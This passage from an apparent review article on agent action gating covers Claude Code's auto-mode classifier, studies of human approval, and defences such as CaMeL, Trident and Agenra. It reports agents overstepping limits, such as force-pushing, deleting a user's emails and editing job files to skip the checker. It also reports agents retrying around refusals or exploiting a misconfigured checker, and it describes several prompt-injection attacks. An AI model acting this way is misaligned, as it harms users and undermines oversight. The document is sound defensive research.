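The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The first stage caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the two stages together caught 83%, so the second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage caught (10.4 ÷ 93.4).

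Suppose agents make 10,000 calls, of which ten are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would on average catch 8.3 of the ten, miss 1.7 and block 40 harmless calls. The first stage alone would miss only 0.7 but block about 850 harmless calls. The second stage therefore avoids blocking roughly 800 harmless calls for each extra dangerous call it lets through.

About five in six of the remaining blocks would still be false alarms. These do fairly little harm, because the agent is told that its action was blocked and can usually find another way to do the job, whereas a deletion that wrongly gets through may be permanent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

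The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, because about nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since all 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Those unnoticed actions may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

### Recognising danger and misjudging consent

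In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of a branch. The classifier recognised the force-push but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

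The classifier failed at the judgement of authority, one of the four stages between hearing and doing, even though comprehension had worked. It resembles the restaurant managers who believed the hoax caller more than a person with a trigger failure, whose stopping process never starts. A stronger veto would not have helped, because the classifier could already block these actions and had detected what was wrong with them.

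Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but as of March it had found no fix that did more good than harm. It now sets a stricter standard for consent in its documentation. A user who wants to clear a blocked action has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action. This makes consent easier to verify, but users have to learn how to phrase it.

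If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the ban from the conversation each time, so the ban disappears if Claude Code compresses a long conversation and drops that message. OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction this way before it deleted her emails. A separate gate that relies on the same shortened conversation would lose the instruction when the agent does. Anthropic recommends writing a fixed rule for any ban that must hold.

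### Would a person do better?

A person who approves each action knows what they meant by their own request, which the classifier tends to misjudge. But people become less careful over time, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they came to click through familiar prompts and skip the review when they were busy.

Many prompts also give users little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users guessing, and that most products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290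 reports in that study. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when they can understand what they are approving. They may also have rejected many plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they saw a danger.

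Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

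The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

Adding a tester to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the tired testers caught six of those, so 110 would still have got through.

The experiment measured people who were clicking through prompts, so it doesn't show how well they could do if they tried. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors the classifier because its main weakness is judging consent. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

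Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

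For many people, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### After the block

An agent usually continues its task after an action is blocked. Claude Code tells it to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal, but a safer method and a workaround can be hard to tell apart. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do.

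OpenAI tested what its models do right after Auto-review refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited faults in a badly configured version of the checker. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. That is encouraging, but a gate should not depend on the agent's good behaviour, so if it blocks one route to a harmful result, it also has to block the others.

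Determined attackers can still get dangerous actions past classifiers of this kind. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

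Auto mode at least fails safely. If the classifier gives no verdict, for example because its request timed out, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Why a stress test found 81% misses

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. They gave the agent 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests were often vague, and the permitted targets sat beside similarly named ones that the agent had to leave alone. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request.

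The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the key allowed.

| | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Nearly half of the misses came from actions that never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files as ordinary files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead, which auto mode allows without a check. The agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to avoid the check.

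Few real computing clusters keep their job list in a file like this, so the test probably exaggerates how often the problem occurs. But many teams control servers by editing configuration files, and for them an edit can matter as much as a command. Claude Code still allows most edits in the project folder without review, though changes to certain protected files now go to the classifier.

The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did judge, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. Ji and colleagues don't think the two results conflict. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents during ordinary work, and someone had noticed each of them. The stress test deliberately used only requests near the limit of what the user had authorised. Because a miss rate depends on the cases tested, neither figure predicts what a given user will experience.

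The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions that it judged, so leniency alone does not explain its errors. It seemed to respond more to the scale of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It rarely blocked a command that deleted a single branch belonging to somebody else, but often blocked one that deleted several branches. Ji and colleagues caution that the mixture of tasks explains part of this pattern. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

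### When nobody has stated the rule

The answer key may be too narrow for the broadest requests. In these, the user asked about "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", but the key permitted cancelling only the user's own jobs. A careful person might also have cancelled a colleague's.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' checkers missed 54% of the unauthorised actions that reached them on Claude Code, 93% on Codex and 80% on Qwen Code. They blocked permitted actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so there was no good evidence that they could distinguish the two.

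Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login software. They resubmitted the same actions to the same checkers.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
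|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter or more lenient checker could not have achieved. Much of the failure in the stress test therefore came from missing information about authority, not from an inability to judge. The Claude Code figures are the least certain because they rest on only 24 unauthorised actions. Its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of these when given the same requests on three occasions.

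Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 questions it received at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

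Yang and colleagues also tested how access to tool results affects a checker, by having nine models judge the recorded actions using the same procedure. With the original requests, adding tool results did not help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated their limits, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command often contains only a number. Checkers that knew the rule but couldn't look up the job's owner missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations, compared with 4% for those that could.

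Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a real drawback, but the experiment can't show whether the protection justifies it, because none of the results contained an injection aimed at the checker. A program could instead look up a job's owner and give the checker only that fact. This might provide much of the benefit of sharing tool results with less exposure to injections, though the researchers didn't test it separately.

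Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even with the limits stated, it approved some actions that it had rated low for authorisation. In one such run, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. A fixed rule to block every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped those 16, though it might also have stopped some legitimate actions.

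The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old files may not know that the folder also contains a colleague's files, and so would not mention them.

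## Can fixed rules and an isolated planner do the gating?

A rule such as "pay only the accounts in our vendor records" requires no judgement about what a user meant. Ordinary software can apply it, and the text of an email cannot make that software do otherwise. A component that applies such rules to an agent's actions is called a reference monitor. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every action, the agent must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify that it works.

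An AI agent's tool calls already pass through ordinary code, where a monitor could check them. But in Ji and colleagues' stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, some file edits skipped the classifier. To check everything, a monitor also has to cover tools that run on another company's servers and instructions that one agent sends to another.

Protection from tampering means that the agent's tools can't change the rules, the record of past calls or the list of approvals. Otherwise, an agent that can edit any file on a computer could rewrite its own permissions. The monitor must also be verifiable, which rules out a language model, because nobody can check how it will respond to every possible input. A program that compares an account number with a list is much easier to check, and can sometimes be mathematically proved correct.

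These monitors normally deny any call that no rule allows. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in conventional security, which shifted from removing malware after an attack to denying by default. The basal ganglia control movement in much the same way, constantly suppressing movements and releasing only some of them.

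### A planner that never reads the email

A monitor has no access to an agent's reasons for proposing a call, so an injected email could still lead the agent to misuse calls that the rules allow. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a design to reduce this risk. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as dividing the agent between two models. A planner reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined reader reads emails and web pages but has no tools for acting on them.

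Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planner can arrange this without seeing the notes. It fetches them, passes them to the reader, and sends the colleague whatever the reader returns. Instructions hidden in the notes could ruin the summary, but they couldn't add a second recipient, because the planner chose the recipient and never read the notes.

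In CaMeL, one version of this design, the planner writes its whole plan as a short Python program before any untrusted text arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and checks each tool call against a security policy. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

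AgentDojo is an easy test for this design because only 20 of its 97 tasks require an agent to work out its next step from what it reads. *Trident* (2026) introduces a rival design and compares it with CaMeL on tasks that nearly all require this. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but with GPT-4.1 it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs, too few to be much use. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reader failed to extract the information that the plan needed.

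A cruder approach lets the agent keep its tools until it first reads something untrusted, then withdraws any that an injection could use. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that this prevents injected instructions from leaking anything that the agent's normal work wouldn't reveal. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent follows a plan written beforehand and that each injection triggers a single call. Under this rule, an agent can still summarise an untrusted email but can't reply to it. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call also passes the security test, so someone has to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

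### Paying the caterer

Trident, which came out in November 2026, lets untrusted text influence the plan, but only through narrow answers to fixed questions. It uses three language models with different inputs, plus a monitor made of ordinary software.

| Component | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | The user's request, the company's standing rules and the tool descriptions | Writes the rules for this task |
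| Planner | The request, the tool descriptions and short answers about the email | Proposes tool calls and asks questions |
| Data model | The request, the email and one set of questions at a time | Answers in a fixed format; has no tools |
| Monitor | Every model's output | Checks it, and runs or denies each tool call |

For example, a user's manager, Jane, forwards the user an email from the caterer of a team event. The user asks the agent to deal with the caterer's requests, pay from the team account and let Jane know. The company's standing rules allow payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file.

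Before any model reads the email, the policy model limits this task to one payment and to messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It can't name the account yet because only the email identifies the vendor requesting payment. The payment rule therefore leaves the account number blank, and the monitor may fill it in only from the vendor records.

The planner then asks for Jane's email. The monitor stores the text and gives the planner a handle, a label for contents that the planner can't see. The planner sends the data model a form asking whether the email contains an invoice, which of the three vendors sent it, how much is due and what to reply. The planner sees the first two answers because those questions have only a few possible answers. The amount and the reply could contain anything, so the planner gets only handles for them.

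The vendor turns out to be Panera. The planner looks up Panera's record, and the monitor copies the account number from that record into the payment rule. The planner proposes a payment to that account, using the handle for the amount. The call fits the rules, so the monitor runs it.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the email saying the caterer's bank details have changed. Only the data model reads that line. The line may cause it to extract the new account number, and the planner may propose paying that account. But the monitor has recorded that the number came from the email, so it denies the payment without asking the user. The planner receives only a notice that the call failed. An injected request to send the guest list to an outside address also fails, because the address belongs to neither Jane nor the vendor contact.

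The amount has less protection. There is no trusted record of what the company owes, so the monitor accepts any figure in the email that is under the cap. A dishonest caterer who billed $4,900 for an $1,800 lunch would get the money. The user can reduce this risk by naming a limit in the request, which the policy model then writes into the rule.

Trident nearly gives each of the four stages between hearing and doing its own component. The data model does most of the comprehension, the rules determine authority, the planner selects actions and the monitor releases them. This arrangement tolerates bad comprehension fairly well, because even if the data model completely misreads the email, the agent doesn't gain permission to pay any additional accounts.

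### How much influence does the email have?

Trident measures what the planner learns from untrusted text in bits. An answer with n possible values costs log₂ n bits, so it costs 1 bit to learn whether the email contains an invoice and about 1.58 bits to learn which of three vendors sent it. The success or failure of a call can also reveal something about hidden text, and the monitor charges one bit whenever it might. An administrator sets a budget β for answers and a budget σ for news of success or failure. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can then bring about at most

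2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. The researchers proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also proved that no call can run unless it satisfies the company's standing rules.

The guarantee about the rules is probably the more useful of the two. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits can encode more than 500,000 sequences. Even a single bit can do damage if it determines whether the agent takes a harmless action or a harmful one that the rules also allow. In the main tests, the researchers set both budgets too high to stop anything, so Trident's results there came from hiding text, checking calls and asking the user.

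### What Trident gains and loses

The researchers wrote 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan had to come from the text that contained the attack. They compared Trident with CaMeL, Progent and FIDES. In Progent, a model writes permissions based on the user's request and updates them as tool results arrive. FIDES hides untrusted values from its planner and, in one version, asks the user to approve calls that break its policy. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

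| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks if the user approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Progent does badly on security because its permissions depend on tool results, so an injection can widen them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks and Trident completed 64.4%. But the FIDES planner had read text derived from untrusted sources in 90% of its runs, and after that the user's approval was the only check. Trident applies the company's rules even to calls that the user has approved.

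If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on these tasks would have succeeded against Trident with any of the four models tested. Users are unlikely to be that careful, since testers refused few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. Trident asked for approval about once per task and marked which parts of a call came from untrusted text. Users might pay more attention to such requests, but this is untested because the researchers simulated the user.

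An approval also has to cover one exact call. In Dongol's example, approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. When a user approves a reply to an email, an injected call can use that approval to send private data instead. The monitor then blocks the user's reply because the approval has already been used.

Most of the successful attacks on Trident occurred in tasks where the email determined what the agent should do, so the attacker's request looked like another task. Three of these tasks told the agent to do whatever the email said, and between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on them succeeded when the user approved everything. Better rules would help little here, because the user has let the email's writer decide what the agent does.

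Agents also complete fewer tasks with Trident. Using GPT-4.1 and with no attack, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with about 86% without a defence. The researchers examined 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. Only one failed because it needed text that Trident hides, though a planner that could read the documents might have made fewer wrong choices. A run with Trident cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 without a defence.

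The researchers chose older models because the newest ones resist the attacks in such tests. Even Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo without Trident. Adding Trident lowered its task completion under attack from 86.8% to 82.4%, with no measurable gain in security. For a resistant model, the case for Trident depends on attacks that the benchmarks don't include.

### When one agent instructs another

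Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents that are secure individually can fail when combined. They built a system from a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

The planners of the database agent and the coordinator never read that instruction. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence that began "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Each agent had kept untrusted text away from its own planner, but the text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

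The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, much as telephone engineers moved switching commands off the voice line. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The other carries data, which the planner can pass to tools but can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Averaged over five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels. Without CaMeL, the rate was zero for GPT-5.5 and 36.1% for GPT-4.1. The drop from 0.2% to zero matters because every attack in that 0.2% used the same gap, which an attacker who knew about it could target.

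Most of the drop in success rate comes from CaMeL. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In several cases, an agent couldn't find records for the exact equipment or dates it needed and returned records for similar equipment or dates instead. The coordinator's program carried on with the wrong data because the planner had written it before the reply arrived. An ordinary agent would have had a chance to notice the problem, but isolation keeps genuine warnings from the planner along with deceptive text.

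### A monitor with proofs

CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track some kinds of influence. For example, if a program sets a value only when an email contains a certain word, the interpreter may still label that value as trusted. Verification should catch flaws like this. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the core of their monitor in Lean so that they could prove properties of the code that checks each call.

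In the main example, an agent has to send Alice one message containing the public part of a confidential report. The monitor checks that the text is labeled public, that the address came from the company directory, and that the user's permissions and the application's limits both still allow a message. It uses up the permission before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt counts and an injected "try again" does not authorize another attempt.

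The proofs cover only part of the system. Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the Python code that passes calls to the core, the descriptions of what each tool does, and the directory. If someone has put a false address in the directory, the monitor will approve it.

When permissions run out after use, widening one can also stop an agent from doing a legitimate job and allow it to do something it shouldn't. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor checks its permissions in that order. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time.

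Agenra can check such changes in advance. The researchers wrote 51 test changes, and Agenra certified all 21 that kept existing jobs working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change isn't necessarily safe, though. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two keeps every existing job working but also permits a second message.

In tests with a Qwen model, fixed attacks made the unprotected agent send the confidential report in 15 of 20 attempts. With Agenra, it never did. A simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand did equally well, so the result supports gating in general more than it supports the proofs. The agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under attack, with or without a guard, since blocking a bad call doesn't return a distracted agent to its task.

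### Rules that nobody wrote

The rules in those tests required the text sent to Alice to be public, but did not require it to come from the report. The researchers later replayed the agents' proposed calls and found five that would have sent Alice unrelated public text. The monitor allowed all five, but the hand-written guard would have blocked them.

The researchers then required the text to come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields, which stopped all five calls. But an agent could still run that tool on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, so they needed another rule about the tool's input. Such a rule seems obvious once someone has seen the failure it prevents, but until then no proof about the monitor will reveal that the rule is missing.

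Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect of missing rules on a model that obeys every attack. On a scale from 0 to 10, average harm was 0.69 with all the rules in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. The exact figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, but harm rose steadily as rules went missing.

Even when a rule exists, it can be badly written. The same researchers tried 33 attack variants against four monitors. A monitor that checked only which tool the agent was using would have allowed 27 of them. Simple checks on the tool's settings would have allowed 18, more careful checks 6, and permissions written for the specific task only 1. For instance, a simple check might accept any web address ending in "ourcompany.com", including "notourcompany.com".

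### Harm within the rules

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the strictest of these monitors with two real models, both small versions of Qwen 2.5. They ran 156 attacks, spread over 13 tasks, against each model. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of them and the larger one in 84%. The monitor let through 2 of the attacks on the smaller model and 12 of those on the larger one.

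All 14 came from one task, in which the agent had to write a status report and the injection told it to include a false statement about the pressure. The agent had permission to write the report and used the right tool and file, and only the content was wrong.

If the attacks were spread evenly, there were 12 for each task, so the larger model's false report got through every time. The monitor's low overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If all 13 tasks had involved writing reports, the monitor might have stopped almost no attacks. The researchers also acknowledge that the monitor's rules matched the answer key they used for scoring, which partly explains its excellent results on the other tasks.

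Model-based screening did better on the false report. When the researchers marked untrusted text and had the same Qwen model look for attacks in it, none of the 156 attacks on the larger model succeeded, but 10% of those on the smaller one did. The attack texts were fixed rather than adapted to the detector, which favours the detector. Using the detector and the monitor together stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller model then completed only 44% of harmless tasks, down from 71% with the monitor alone.

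Isolating the planner doesn't solve this problem either. Dongol notes that an injection can still corrupt the quarantined reader's answers. If the user asks for a report on the pressure and the reader gives a false answer, that answer goes into the report even though every step follows the planner's plan.

Sometimes a rule can compare content with known facts. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, studied an agent that schedules maintenance using predictions of how many more operating cycles a machine will last. A tool call that lists a healthy machine as having three cycles left could pass every check on permissions and sources and still lead to an expensive, unnecessary repair.

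ConfGuard adds a rule from physics. A machine's remaining life can't rise, and can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use, so a machine with 80 cycles left can't have 3 left after one more cycle. On data from aircraft engines, the rule cut a covert attacker's reach on healthy engines from 52.9% to 4.6%, while sending 2.7% of clean readings to a person.

This kind of check only works for quantities that follow a known law. ConfGuard checks how urgent a repair is but not the rest of the work order, and Arunkumar and colleagues report that it doesn't stop attacks that change only the other details.

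## Do executive modules modelled on the brain control what an agent does?

Some researchers have modelled agent controls on the prefrontal cortex rather than on the reference monitors used in computer security. Two of the designs below can reject an action, and both sharply reduced forbidden actions in tests. But a module's name is not evidence that it controls actions. An audit of one agent system with 25 modules named after mental functions or parts of the brain found that none of them influenced which steps the system took.

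### An artificial prefrontal cortex

In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who can keep their language and knowledge but lose the ability to plan and carry out a goal. They call for an "Artificial Prefrontal Cortex", a separate layer of software that would break goals into steps, manage memory and choose tools. A second module, named after the anterior cingulate cortex, would monitor for conflicts and drift from the task. Both would run on the user's own device, with direct access to its files and sensors, in line with the paper's main argument that agents belong there and not in the cloud.

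The comparison makes frontal damage sound more uniform than it is, since Teuber found that many men with frontal wounds had only subtle problems. It also describes a similarity in behaviour, which could have different causes in a patient and a language model. Tian and colleagues define the modules by their functions, but a module that notices a conflict may not be able to block an action. They present the second module as a research priority, so there are no results to judge it by.

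### Rules inside the agent's own reasoning

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose that agents should govern themselves as conscientious employees do. Before any consequential action, the agent reads rules at four levels: the whole organisation, the workflow, the agent itself and the current situation. It then reasons about whether the rules permit the action, and goes ahead, changes the action or refers it to a person. The paper compares this check to inhibitory control in the brain, and the model's context window to working memory.

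The check receives the agent's entire context, including any injected text, and blocks an action only if the agent decides not to take it. It is therefore not an action gate, because the same model both proposes and approves the action.

Bandara and colleagues prefer this arrangement to an outside check. They cite research suggesting that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them, and that enforcement fails when nobody is watching. But that weakness doesn't apply to a gate that checks every tool call. Bandara and colleagues also acknowledge that language models don't internalise rules as people do. A model reads the rules afresh each time, can reach different verdicts on the same question, and remains open to prompt injection.

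They also cite patients who can state a rule but not apply it, and conclude that self-control requires active reasoning before acting. Luria's patient suggests that such reasoning may not be enough, because she restated her instructions and still broke them. Similarly, the largest Gemma 2 model calculated which button to press and then usually pressed another.

In case studies, Bandara and colleagues assessed how accurately and consistently agents complied with rules, whether they referred the right cases to people, and how easily an auditor could follow their reasoning. They conclude that rules embedded in an agent's reasoning work better than external enforcement. But good compliance in case studies can't show that an agent is unable to skip checking the rules or argue its way past them.

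### A fresh copy as reviewer

Seth Herd's post *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposes more separation. A fresh copy of a language model receives a description of the agent's plan and its goals, but not the conversation that produced the plan. It has to explain how the plan could fail and name the worst side effect. Other copies estimate how likely these outcomes are. If the risks exceed a set limit, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person. Herd's *System 2 Alignment* distinguishes this kind of review from deliberation, which is closer to what Bandara and colleagues propose.

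The fresh copy has not read the web page that misled the agent, but Herd points out that an injection can still reach it inside the plan's description. The copy may also share the original's blind spots. A plan also leaves out details that matter. For example, "Clean up old branches" could pass review and still lead to a command that deletes a colleague's work. Herd expects developers to feel some pressure to weaken a reviewer that vetoes too many plans. The post reports no experiments, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

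### A monitor for illegal moves

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) introduces and tests a planner made of six modules, and compares the modules to regions of the prefrontal cortex. Each module is GPT-4 with different instructions and up to three examples. The Actor proposes moves, and the Monitor checks each one against the rules of the task. If a move is illegal, the Monitor rejects it and explains why, and the Actor has to propose another. The other modules set subgoals, predict the result of a move, estimate how close that result is to the goal, and determine when the task is finished.

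The researchers added the Monitor because, in earlier tests, language models planned routes between rooms that weren't connected, even though they could identify those routes as invalid when asked separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a journal version of the work, describes the general problem as one of coordination, because models can often perform each function alone but struggle to combine them.

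One test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers reworded it so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions it had seen in training. With three discs, the full planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 alone and made no illegal moves.

They then removed one module at a time. Without the Monitor, 31% of moves were illegal. Removing the search through future moves or the module that sets subgoals also reduced the number of problems solved, but illegal moves stayed at zero. The Monitor therefore had a distinct function, even though it ran on the same GPT-4 as the Actor.

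This is good evidence that a separate check can catch errors a model makes while working on something else, but it doesn't show that the check has to resemble the brain. The anterior cingulate cortex, which Mondal and colleagues compare to the Monitor, is best known for detecting conflict between competing responses, not for checking whether moves follow rules. A few lines of code could also enforce the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. Newer models may make fewer illegal moves, which would give the Monitor fewer errors to catch.

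### A plan and an adjudicator

*Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the vocabulary of cognitive control but cites no neuroscience. Its system resembles an isolated planner. Before the agent reads any outside material, the system turns the user's request into an "Intent Graph", a diagram of the tool calls the task should need and their permitted order.

Ordinary code checks that the graph allows each proposed call to come next and that the call's settings come from the user's request or an approved earlier step. If the user asked for a summary of meeting notes and the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the email won't be in the graph. The call then goes to a second component, the adjudicator, which can approve it, block it or ask the user.

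The adjudicator combines four scores between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × similarity + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × trust + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

Similarity measures how closely the action and the agent's justification match the user's goal. A language model estimates how necessary the action is. Trust depends on the source that prompted the action. Risk is a fixed number for each tool, such as 0.1 for reading a file and 1.0 for transferring money. In the tests, the adjudicator approved any action that scored at least 0.5 and rejected the rest.

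| Agent's model | Measure | No defence | With CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Successful attacks | 11.99% | 0.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tasks completed under attack | 81.67% | 86.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tasks completed without attack | 89.69% | 87.63% |
| Kimi K2 | Successful attacks | 29.50% | 0.53% |
| Kimi K2 | Tasks completed under attack | 74.18% | 82.51% |
| Kimi K2 | Tasks completed without attack | 86.60% | 84.54% |

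These AgentDojo results are impressive because the agent lost so little of its usefulness. But for DeepSeek, nearly all the improvement came from one of the four kinds of attack. Without a defence, that kind succeeded 41.31% of the time, and the other three succeeded less than 3% of the time.

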